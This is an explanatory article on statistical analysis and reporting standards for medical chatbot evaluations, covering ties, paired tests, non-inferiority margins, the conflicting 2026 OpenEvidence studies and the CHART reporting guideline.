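Here *s* is 0 for System A and 1 for System B, *c*ₖ measures how hard it is to get a rating above *k*, and *b* is the difference between the systems. If *b* is 0.69, B's odds of getting a rating above any given *k* are twice A's. If 60% of A's answers were acceptable, its odds would be 1.5. B's odds would then be 3, so 75% of its answers would be acceptable. Researchers can add terms for difficult cases and strict graders.

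The formula assumes that *b* is the same at every boundary, which isn't true of the ten answers above. B reaches "excellent" more often than A but "acceptable" less often, and no single value of *b* can describe both. The share of answers at each level is therefore worth reporting, whatever the method of analysis.

### Reporting ties

Suppose a chatbot wins 45, ties 30 and loses 25 of the 100 cases in a pairwise comparison. The table shows five ways to report this, alongside a real result in which an LLM judge compared Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues' version of Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma.

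| Way of reporting | Invented: 45 wins, 30 ties, 25 losses | Real: 228 wins, 151 ties, 137 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 45% | 44% |
| Won, out of decided cases | 64% | 62% |
| At least as good | 75% | 73% |
| Win rate, with a tie as half a win | 60% | 59% |
| Win difference | 20 points | 18 points |

All five are correct, so an advertiser can choose between "preferred in 45% of cases" and "at least as good in 75%". The losing chatbot's maker could truthfully say its product was at least as good in 55% of the invented cases.

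Leaving out ties can make a small difference look large. A chatbot with nine wins, 86 ties and five losses has also won 64% of decided cases, but its win difference is only four points. Readers can calculate any version of the result from the numbers of wins, ties and losses. They also need a confidence interval, which for the earlier invented result runs from about 4 to 36 points, assuming that the 100 cases are independent.

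### Paired cases, repeated ratings and many tests

When two systems answer the same cases, the analysis should compare them case by case. In this invented test, A gives an acceptable answer in 80 of 100 cases and B in 70:

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 68 | 12 |
| A not acceptable | 2 | 18 |

If each system had answered a different set of 100 cases, two equally good systems would show a gap this large about 10% of the time. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the 14 cases where the verdicts differ. Two equally good systems would split those roughly seven to seven, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen only about 1% of the time. The paired test is more sensitive because it ignores cases that were easy or hard for both systems.

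Several ratings of one conversation provide less information than one rating each of several conversations. Suppose five doctors each grade the same 100 conversations, and the correlation between their ratings of a conversation is 0.5. The 500 ratings then carry about as much information as 167 independent ones (500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5)). An analysis that treats all 500 as independent will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

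The VERA-MH researchers dealt with this by resampling whole conversations, rather than the 1,350 individual ratings, when they calculated their intervals. But the 90 conversations used only ten patient profiles, all played by language models, so ten new profiles might change the results more than the intervals suggest.

The analysis should also group ratings by grader. If a strict doctor grades only Chatbot A and a lenient one grades only Chatbot B, the difference between the doctors will look like a difference between the chatbots, so each doctor should grade both. Shah and colleagues had each actor interact with every system and adjusted their analysis for the scenario and the actor. However, they converted the 1-to-5 ratings to percentages, which assumes that the steps between ratings are equal.

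They also compared systems on 14 broad ratings and seven case-specific domains, using the 5% threshold for each. Running 21 tests this way can easily produce a false positive, and they don't mention a correction in their statistical methods. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.24%. It is strict, especially when the measures overlap, so it can hide real differences. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by choosing one main outcome in advance and treating the others as exploratory.

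Correcting for multiple comparisons can change the conclusion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians' disagreement varied significantly across medical specialties overall, but none of the 300 differences between pairs of specialties remained significant after the correction.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equally safe

Suppose chatbot A gives harmful advice in two of 200 cases and chatbot B in six others. A paired test finds no significant difference (*p* = 0.29). B's maker would be wrong to advertise the two as equally safe on this basis, because the test was too small to tell whether B is slightly safer or much more dangerous. B gave harmful advice three times as often, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.7 percentage points in B's favor to 4.7 points against it.

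To support a claim of similar safety, researchers can run a non-inferiority test. Before the test, they set a margin, which is the largest disadvantage they would accept. They then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. With a margin of one percentage point, the possible results include:

| 95% interval for B's harm rate minus A's, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.8 | B is non-inferior |
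| 0.2 to 0.9 | B is worse, but by less than the margin, so it is still non-inferior |
| −0.7 to 4.7 | Inconclusive |
| 1.2 to 4.0 | B is worse by more than the margin |

Choosing the margin is a clinical decision, since a margin of one percentage point allows 10,000 additional harmful answers per million. Clinicians and patients might accept that for a tool that reaches people who have no doctor, but not for one that replaces a nurse. Smaller margins also require larger tests. If both systems really gave harmful advice in 1% of cases, and their errors were unrelated, researchers would need about 1,550 cases for an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority with a one-point margin.

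Shah and colleagues call AI co-clinician "statistically non-inferior" to the doctors in communication and counseling, where it scored 75% and the doctors scored 92%. They don't state a non-inferiority margin in their statistical methods, and a 17-point gap could count as non-inferior only if the margin were larger than 17 points. The result seems to be an ordinary non-significant difference in a study with 30 consultations per group.

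The same mistake can occur when approving an automatic grader. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) let a grader pass if the confidence interval for its agreement score included the physicians' average. A smaller validation sample widens that interval, which makes it easier for a poor grader to pass. With a non-inferiority margin, a wider interval would make passing harder.

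## Why did two 2026 studies of the same clinical tool reach opposite results?

In June 2026, two research teams released blinded comparisons of OpenEvidence with general-purpose models, using real questions from clinicians. In one study, all 12 graders ranked the general models above OpenEvidence, while in the other, physicians preferred OpenEvidence on every quality they judged. The opposite results could have several causes, because the studies differed in where the questions came from, how the researchers got answers from each product, and who graded the answers and how. A third test, from July, helps narrow down the causes.

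### The NYU study

In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that general models had beaten two clinical tools. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on June 12, 2026. The paper's senior author, Eric Oermann, directs a health AI laboratory at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York.

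The published version compares OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a widely used clinical reference work, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers tested them on 500 exam questions from MedQA, 500 HealthBench questions, and 100 queries that clinicians had sent to NYU's private version of GPT while caring for patients. The general models did better than the two clinical tools on all three sets.

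The real queries are the strongest part of the study because doctors judged the answers. Twelve physicians took part, three for each answer, and they didn't know which system had written it. They gave scores from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The researchers also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. The journal's published *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the authors' replies, gives these results:

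| System | Average score | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

Every statistically significant difference was between one of the top three systems and one of the bottom three. OpenEvidence did no better than a free search feature.

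UpToDate's ranking depends heavily on how refusals are counted. If each refusal scored 1, the answers it gave averaged about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's. If refusals were excluded, its answers scored lowest of the six. A hospital might prefer a tool that declines a question to one that guesses, but a refusal doesn't help a doctor who needs an answer while a patient waits.

OpenEvidence was comparable to the other systems in correctness but scored only 2.84 for clarity, the lowest of the six. The researchers sorted the graders' comments on low-scoring answers into types of error. OpenEvidence received four comments about factual errors, compared with three each for GPT-5.2 and Claude. But it received 13 of the 18 comments about disorganized answers, and more about missing safety information than any other system. Comments were optional and the researchers chose the categories afterwards,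 so these counts are only a rough guide. No system produced significantly more harmful content or hallucinations than the others.

Doctors who rated the same answer often gave it different scores. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was only 0.10 to 0.20, although 89–95% of the ratings were within one point of each other. The doctors agreed much more on the overall ranking of the systems. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.65. Each doctor rated about 25 answers per system, so much of the disagreement over single answers averaged out.

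### What peer review changed

The version first sent to reviewers relied on MedQA and HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. It had no real queries and no human graders. The reviewers had three main objections.

One problem was circularity, because OpenAI had created HealthBench, the grader and GPT-5, one of the top-scoring systems in that version. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and added the test with real queries and physicians. The panel reduced OpenAI's influence, but the study was also testing those three models. A reviewer pointed out that some circularity remained and asked for the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. The researchers agreed, and the published paper calls the HealthBench results supplementary.

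Another possible explanation is contamination. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions in training. But those models also led on the 100 hospital queries, which had not been published, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. It may still have widened the gap on the public benchmarks.

The last was unequal access. The researchers queried the general models through APIs but typed questions for the clinical tools into a browser by hand, more than 2,000 times. A browser product may have hidden instructions or cut its answers short. The researchers kept this arrangement, saying the clinical tools had no public API. They also rejected a suggestion to match the answers' length or format, because clinicians experience both as part of the product. That is a good reason to leave OpenEvidence's answers alone, but the general models' answers came from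 an API, so they weren't what a doctor sees in the ChatGPT or Gemini app. The researchers replied that hospitals often use general models through APIs but can't use the clinical tools that way.

The revision also made the MedQA and HealthBench comparison less even. The researchers updated the general models to February 2026 versions but kept the clinical tools' answers from September to November 2025. One reviewer had already warned that such benchmarks partly measure how new a model is. This problem doesn't affect the real queries, which the researchers put to all the systems in February.

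### The Feng study

Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers three days after the NYU paper appeared and asked if they would run a new comparison. The group released its preprint less than two weeks later. The lead author is Jean Feng, who works on epidemiology and biostatistics at the University of California, San Francisco.

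The preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compares OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence between June 7 and June 14. A language model lightly reworded the questions to protect privacy. The researchers sent these versions to all four systems through APIs and displayed every answer in the same format.

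OpenEvidence then emailed 12,000 American physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. They made 1,156 blinded pairwise comparisons of answers to 620 questions from their own specialties, judging five qualities.

The main analysis used the physicians who saw the answers without citations. The table shows each system's win difference in percentage points, averaged over its three opponents:

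| | OpenEvidence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | −21.1 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | −19.4 | −13.7 | 3.5 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | −22.1 | −14.1 | −2.7 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | −30.2 | −3.8 | 3.1 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | −18.0 | −8.6 | 0.5 |

OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy has a 95% interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But many of the wins were small. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians called "much better", the lead fell to 9.6 points. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, less accurate about 15% of the time, and equally accurate the rest of the time.

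OpenEvidence had its largest lead on source quality, even though these physicians couldn't see the citations. They may have relied on guidelines named in the text, or an answer they liked may have seemed better sourced. Half the comparisons took about two minutes or less, which left little time to read two answers, make five judgments and check anything. The five results are probably not independent.

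Agreement was modest in this study too. Two physicians who saw the same pair of answers were within one step of each other on the five-point scale about 75% of the time, compared with 52% if they had chosen at random. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the qualities and only 0.09 for verifiability. The preprint describes the higher values as "moderate to high", but they are "fair" on the scale commonly used to interpret kappa.

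The researchers checked several possible sources of bias:

| Comparisons included | OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 24.7 | 18.4 to 30.8 |
| Citations visible | 35.7 | 27.8 to 43.5 |
| Graders with an OpenEvidence account | 33.8 | 27.3 to 40.4 |
| Graders without an account | 22.6 | 15.4 to 29.7 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | 35.9 | 29.5 to 42.1 |
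| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | 17.2 | 9.3 to 25.0 |
| HealthBench questions | 14.1 | 3.3 to 25.3 |

OpenEvidence led in every row. Familiarity and length may have increased its lead, but they don't explain all of it. The two rows on length are hard to interpret because GPT-5.5, the lowest-rated system, gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, so OpenEvidence's longer answers were often compared with GPT-5.5's. All three general models did better when their answers were longer.

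The study used the same three general models as judges, and they mostly agreed with the physicians about first place. GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', compared with 0.27 for Claude's and 0.47 for Gemini's. Combining the three judges didn't help, as it gave a correlation of −0.07.

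OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company. They wrote the analysis plan in advance, and Feng analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. They also published the questions, answers, ratings and code, so others can check the analysis. But publishing the data doesn't remove the effect of OpenEvidence's role in recruitment. Physicians who answer an email from OpenEvidence may differ from the 98.8% who didn't complete the evaluation, and the sender's name could have suggested whose product was being tested.

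### What the companies and researchers said

OpenEvidence called on *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU paper and apologize publicly. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest and irredeemable methodological flaws". The company said the authors had asked for API access to build a competing medical AI product for their hospital, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Spichak notes that they submitted the paper on December 1, 2025, more than six months before publication. Whether they wrote it in response to the refusal depends on when the company refused.

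Oermann replied that the authors stood by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests under journal and institutional policies. If the allegation were true, readers should have been told, but it wouldn't show that the 12 blinded physicians graded wrongly.

The company's criticisms of the method are easier to check. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* compares them with the peer-review file and finds that the reviewers had raised similar concerns. OpenEvidence was also right that the researchers added the real queries only after peer review, but that addition undermines the company's charge that they had ignored contamination. OpenEvidence gave an example in which HealthBench marked its answer down by 20% for lacking a particular email header. The example shows that a criterion can be petty, but it doesn't show how often this happened.

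Nadler, OpenEvidence's chief executive, told Palmer that the company had chosen not to train on benchmark questions and rejected the premise of such comparisons. But Kucharski notes that OpenEvidence itself announced a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam in 2025. He asks whether the company would have dismissed the exam as unrepresentative if its tool had done badly.

UpToDate made the narrower complaint that the sample was small, that others couldn't reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard for the right answers. The researchers had published their scoring guide and some sample queries, but not all 100. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the company that owns UpToDate, also told Palmer that LLM graders tend to favor answers that resemble their own. That criticism applies to the HealthBench results, but not to the physicians' ratings.

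Wolters Kluwer's *Clinical AI evaluation must go beyond benchmark wins* (2026), published before the dispute, describes UpToDate's evaluation method, which checks whether answers are faithful to trusted clinical content and come from an approved knowledge base. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in UpToDate's chatbot, but would be a poor way to compare the chatbot with OpenEvidence, which draws on other sources.

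Outside experts were less dismissive of the NYU study. Spichak quotes Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, and Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, who both found the real queries its most convincing part. Ghassemi also thought broad ratings would favor general models because they write more fluently. Rodman looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model, so he might well agree with either study, depending on the question.

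### A third result from NOHARM

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of medical advice. They updated their preprint in July 2026 with results for 20 recent general models and four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health.

The cases came from requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The researchers altered details to protect patients. For each of 100 cases, they listed possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A high rating meant that omitting the action could harm the patient, and a low rating meant that taking it could. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave that action the most extreme rating. Ten variations of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, brought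 the total to 1,100.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion, and her doctor asked whether treatment could continue. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised continuing at a slower infusion rate, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

A language model compared each answer with the physicians' ratings. Its agreement with physicians (weighted kappa 0.80) was about the same as their agreement with one another (0.78).

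Palmer reports that the clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for the general models. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so the score depends heavily on thoroughness. When the researchers explicitly asked for a complete answer, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical tools still did better as a group. Correcting for answer length barely changed the ranking.

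Wu and colleagues found no significant differences among the four clinical tools, but the companies still claimed to have won. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026) ranked Doximity first, and two weeks later AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranked AMBOSS first. The data don't show that either tool is safer or less safe than OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence's headline about physicians choosing its product came from a separate part of the study, in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans. For two of their six cases, they could use any resource they liked.

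That part of the study shows how much a tool's benefit depends on its user. Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those using conventional resources, but they left out many of its good suggestions. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's.

#### Checking for contamination

The researchers published 30% of the cases in June and kept the rest private. To see what cheating would look like, they gave one model the published answers in its instructions and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. None of the systems in the study showed this pattern.

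Comparing public and private cases wouldn't reveal whether a company had kept the questions from earlier testing. Before some companies provided API access, the researchers had typed the 100 original cases into clinical products by hand. A company could have kept those questions, including the ones that later stayed private, though it wouldn't have had the physicians' ratings. For the API tests, the researchers asked companies not to store the cases.

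This may explain Nadler's objection to re-tests, which he made to Lazarus. According to the preprint, one clinical system was being updated during the manual testing, and its maker asked for a repeat. The researchers reported both results, so readers who share Nadler's concern can ignore the second.

### Which differences could explain the reversal?

The main differences between the three tests are as follows, with only the real queries from the NYU study included:

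| | NYU study | Feng study | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools as a group |
| Source of questions | A hospital's GPT service | OpenEvidence | Doctors' requests to specialists |
| Access to clinical tools | Browser | API | API |
| Clinical tools tested | February 2026 | June 2026 | May–June 2026 |
| Format | Each system's own | The same for all | Text, read by a language model |
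| Graders | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched by specialty | A language model using physicians' ratings |
| Method | Scores from 1 to 4 | Pairwise comparison | List of good and bad actions |

Newer general models probably don't explain the opposite results. Feng and colleagues used later versions of GPT and Claude, which should normally do better, not worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat OpenEvidence in one study and lost to it in the other. OpenEvidence could have improved between February and June, but it has no public version numbers to help check this.

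The source of the questions is a more plausible cause. Each study took its questions from a source tied to one of the competing products. Doctors may send a quick drug question to OpenEvidence and ask GPT to reason through a case, and a company naturally designs its product around the questions its users ask. OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was smaller on HealthBench questions than on questions from its own users, though the intervals overlap.

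But the source of the questions doesn't seem to be enough to explain the opposite results, since both studies used HealthBench questions. The clinical tools also won on NOHARM, whose questions doctors had written for human specialists. On the queries from NYU's GPT service, Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT.

Oermann suggested to Palmer that the way doctors asked their questions could matter. NYU's doctors tended to write short queries, while the OpenEvidence questions were reportedly far longer. The preprint's random sample of 20 questions gives little support for this. The longest has 30 words, and one is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

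The studies probably reached opposite results partly because they scored different qualities. The NYU graders scored clarity, where OpenEvidence was weakest, and didn't score citations. Feng's physicians didn't judge clarity, but they did judge source quality and verifiability, where OpenEvidence did well. However, both groups of physicians also judged accuracy and completeness, and OpenEvidence led on both in the Feng study.

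The choice of graders may also have affected the results. Feng and colleagues point out that the 12 NYU graders came from a single institution and, as far as is known, weren't matched to the questions by specialty. A heart specialist might notice a mistake that a general physician would miss. The NYU doctors might also have favored GPT because their hospital provides it and they were used to its style, just as physicians with OpenEvidence accounts favored OpenEvidence more strongly. This is speculation, because the NYU study didn't compare graders by familiarity.

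Scores and pairwise comparisons can disagree, but the method alone is unlikely to reverse such a consistent result. A doctor who gives OpenEvidence a 3 and Gemini a 4 would normally prefer Gemini in a side-by-side comparison. NOHARM also used criteria and an LLM judge, much like HealthBench, and the clinical tools still did better. Answer length can explain part of GPT-5.5's poor result, but Claude, Gemini and OpenEvidence wrote answers of similar length in the Feng study.

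The remaining possible explanation is how researchers accessed the clinical tools. The tools lost when researchers used a browser and won both times researchers used an API. NOHARM provides more direct evidence because its researchers tried both methods on the 100 original cases, and the browser result was worse wherever they had both. Copying an answer from a web page can also scramble its headings or cut it off, which could have contributed to OpenEvidence's low clarity score. Feng and colleagues said they used the API partly to avoid such problems.

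Even this evidence is incomplete, because access and test date changed together in both comparisons. The manual tests on NOHARM took place in April and May and the API tests in May and June, so product updates could explain some of the difference. The NYU study likewise tested OpenEvidence four months before the Feng study did.

Even if the access route caused the difference, the NYU result wouldn't necessarily be wrong. Most doctors use OpenEvidence through its website or app, so a browser test might reflect what they see better than an API test. The browser test would be unfair only if the researchers damaged the answers while copying them. The companies also decide who gets API access. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence would grant it case by case and would want to advise researchers on how to run their tests.

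### A test that would separate the causes

The two studies can't be combined to find the cause because too many things changed at once. Consider just the questions and the access route. The NYU study used hospital questions with a browser, and the Feng study used OpenEvidence's questions with an API. Nobody has tested the other two combinations. In this invented example, two very different explanations fit the same pair of results:

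| Questions and access route | OpenEvidence's lead if questions matter most | OpenEvidence's lead if access matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital questions, browser | −15 | −15 |
| Hospital questions, API | −5 | 15 |
| OpenEvidence questions, browser | 10 | −10 |
| OpenEvidence questions, API | 20 | 20 |

In the middle column, changing the questions moves the result by 25 points and changing the access route moves it by 10. In the last column, changing the questions moves it by 5 points and changing the access route moves it by 30. Only the two middle rows can show which explanation is right.

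A crossed design would test every combination of question source, system and access route. Researchers could take 100 questions from NYU and 100 from OpenEvidence, and put each one to four systems through both a browser and an API, producing 1,600 answers. They would need to collect all the answers in the same week, so that updates didn't become another explanation for differences in the results. The general models should be tested through both routes too, because their apps and APIs can also differ.

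The researchers could then show some answers in their original format and others in a uniform one. They could randomly assign physicians to score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs, using the same list of qualities for both methods. Recruiting both specialists and general physicians from several hospitals would show whether the choice of graders matters. A larger study could add questions from a neutral source such as NOHARM.

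A larger test would require the hospital queries, which NYU has not published in full, and OpenEvidence's permission to use its API. A smaller test would need only the permission. Researchers could ask OpenEvidence the same 100 questions through its website and its API on the same day, then have blinded physicians compare the answers. If the physicians found them equally good, the difference between using the website and the API would be unlikely to explain the studies' opposite results.

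Any new test would also need newer models. By July, NOHARM's researchers were testing GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and OpenEvidence has since introduced Osler as its default. Because the products ranked in June have changed, a crossed study today couldn't determine which was better then. It could still show how much a result depends on the questions, the access route and the graders.

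## What must be reported so that others can check a comparison?

Readers can look for the causes of the OpenEvidence disagreement because both research teams described their questions, graders and route of access. Many studies of medical chatbots leave out more basic facts. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) describes a review of 137 studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% gave details such as the date of the queries, the number of chat sessions or the number of prompts. Most didn't identify the model and chatbot well enough for a reader to know which product the researchers tested.

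### The CHART checklist

The collaborative wrote CHART (the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) to fix this. The group drew 120 possible items from the review and invited 1,043 people, including clinicians, AI researchers, journal editors and patients, to vote on them in two rounds. About half (531) voted in both. A panel of 48 then settled the list in three meetings in 2024, and researchers who had written earlier chatbot studies tried it out on published papers. Six journals published CHART simultaneously in August 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network, which catalogs reporting guidelines for health research.

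The checklist has 12 items divided into 39 parts. These matter most for a comparison:

| Subject | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version and latest update of both the model and the chatbot |
| Prompts | Exact wording, where the questions came from, who wrote them and whether patients helped |
| Queries | Route of access, day, city and country, whether each question had its own chat, and every answer |
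| Reference standard | What counts as a correct answer |
| Graders | How many there were, their background and whether they knew which chatbot they were grading |
| Harms | How the authors looked for harmful, biased or misleading answers, and what they found |

Authors should also explain how they chose the sample size, what role the funder played, and where readers can find the protocol and data.

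The longer companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), gives the reasons for each item. A version such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is more useful than "GPT-4o" because companies may update a model without announcing it or changing its name. The city matters because available models and recommended treatments vary between places. Authors should say whether each question had its own chat because earlier messages can influence later answers.

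The same paper illustrates the checklist items with an invented study of ChatGPT's advice on appendicitis. ChatGPT is right in 58 of 60 cases. In one of the other two, surgeons think its advice against an operation could have caused considerable harm, yet the "harms" entry says the researchers detected no harmful responses. The paper warns that its examples aren't models of good research, and this one shows that authors can complete every item and still contradict themselves.

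CHART is a guide to reporting, and the collaborative notes that no tool yet exists for judging the quality of chatbot studies. Medical AI research as a whole also has more guides to reporting than tools for judging quality. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* (Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues, 2025) found 26 reporting guides, 16 appraisal tools and only two tools for assessing risk of bias in a search up to April 2024.

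### Guidelines for other kinds of study

CHART applies when researchers put questions to a chatbot and evaluate its responses. It doesn't cover randomized trials or studies that follow patients over time, although the collaborative plans extensions for other designs. Three older guidelines cover neighboring kinds of research:

| Guideline | Kind of study | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CHART | Questions to a chatbot, with graded answers | Doctors grade two chatbots' answers to 100 questions about headaches |
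| TRIPOD-LLM | Development, tuning or evaluation of a language model | A hospital adapts a model to summarize its notes and tests the summaries |
| DECIDE-AI | Early clinical evaluation of a decision-support system | Ten doctors use a tool with real patients for a month |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomized trial of an AI system | Researchers randomly assign patients to Chatbot A or Chatbot B |

One study can fall under two guidelines. The CHART Collaborative suggests that researchers running a randomized trial of a chatbot use both CHART and the guideline for trials.

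They would need both, because CONSORT-AI dates from 2020, before ChatGPT. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 reports of such trials against it. Only 17 (23%) fully reported the version of the AI system, and 27 (36%) fully reported errors. The standard for reporting the version was strict, since naming the model without stating whether it had changed during the trial earned only partial credit. CONSORT-AI also has no items for the system prompt (the hidden instructions to the model), the model's settings or the route of access, so a trial report could satisfy every item and still omit something that changes how a chatbot behaves.

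### What a test of conversations has to add

CHART covers conversations only briefly. Its checklist has authors state whether they entered their prompts in separate chats or one continuous dialogue, and an accompanying diagram has a space for the number of follow-up prompts. That is enough detail for a test in which a researcher types the same three messages into every chatbot, but not for one in which a simulated patient replies differently to each chatbot.

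As of December 2026, there seems to be no extension of CHART for multi-turn dialogue. In February, *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and Bluethgen, 2026) introduced a broader checklist, an international guideline for medical studies of language models and other large general-purpose models. In July, *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a review of chatbots for cancer patients, recommended describing how a system remembers earlier messages and measuring consistency and safety over the whole interaction.

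Until there is an agreed list, authors can work out what to add by asking what another team would need to repeat the test. To repeat the Doctorina study, for example, a team would need the case files, the model that played the patient, the instructions given to that model, the limits on questions and exchanges, the full transcripts, and a record of who ended each conversation. If a product remembers users between chats, authors should say whether they switched that memory off.

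### Three studies that followed CHART

By September 2026, studies that used CHART had settled into a pattern in which researchers choose a condition, write a few dozen questions, put them to five chatbots and have specialists grade the answers. *Accuracy and Short-Term Consistency of Generative AI Chatbots* (İlgenli, Avcı and Köse, 2026) did this for endodontics, the branch of dentistry that includes root canal treatment. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* (Miao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on a common vaginal condition, and *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on nerve pain caused by diabetes.

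| | İlgenli and colleagues | Miao and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 26 | 61 | 60 |
| Answers per question from each chatbot | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Follow-up messages | None | None | None |
| Dates of testing | July 9, 16 and 23, 2025 | July 10–14, 2026 | July 10–14, 2026 |
| Publication | September 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 |
| Graders | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Other studies have followed the same plan, including *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* (42 questions) and *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* (20 questions).

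None of the three studies in the table tested a conversation. Every question was complete in itself, and a chatbot that asked for more information never got it. In the two studies of patient advice, the researchers wrote the questions without involving patients. The studies report all this, as CHART requires, but their tests still resemble an exam more than a consultation.

The dental study was also out of date when it appeared, 14 months after its first day of testing. It covered GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have replaced, so a dentist choosing a chatbot in September 2026 could learn only from its method, not its ranking. Faster publication is possible, since the other two papers appeared about two months after testing.

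The same five researchers wrote the vaginosis and nerve-pain studies, and they questioned the same five chatbots in the same city on the same days. In both studies, ChatGPT generally had the best scores for content and the Chinese chatbot Doubao had lower ones. If something unusual affected Doubao that week, it could have affected both results, so a reviewer who counted them as two independent confirmations would be too confident.

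CHART can't ensure that a study is independent of vendors either. A company could choose the questions, pay the graders, test its own chatbot, disclose all of this and still meet every requirement.

#### What good reporting made visible

The disclosures in these papers still help readers find problems that a ranking alone would hide. In the dental study, MedGebra, a tool for medical professionals, scored significantly below the other four chatbots. İlgenli and colleagues point out that its makers trained it on Saudi guidelines, while the graders judged it against American and European ones. Its low score is therefore a poor measure of how well it would serve dentists in Saudi Arabia.

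The dental researchers asked every question nine times, which also showed how much the chatbots varied. They used weighted kappa to compare each chatbot's scores on different days. Kappa ranged from 0.69 to 0.73 for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.74 for MedGebra, so testing MedGebra on a single day could have been misleading. The other two studies collected only one answer per question, so they couldn't measure this variation.

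But the dental paper doesn't report how often its graders disagreed or the average score of each chatbot. The graders worked separately at first, without knowing which chatbot they were grading, but the researchers kept only the scores agreed after discussion, so nobody can calculate the disagreement rate. The results section gives test statistics and rank-based comparisons, which show that MedGebra did worse than the other four chatbots but not how accurate any of the five was.

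Miao and colleagues are unusually frank about the gaps in their study. They didn't record whether they used free or paid versions, whether they were logged in, or whether a website had switched to a weaker fallback model. They questioned the chatbots on different dates in a fixed order, so they can't separate a chatbot's performance from the effect of the date. The graders could see which chatbot had written each answer, and the researchers hadn't registered a protocol.

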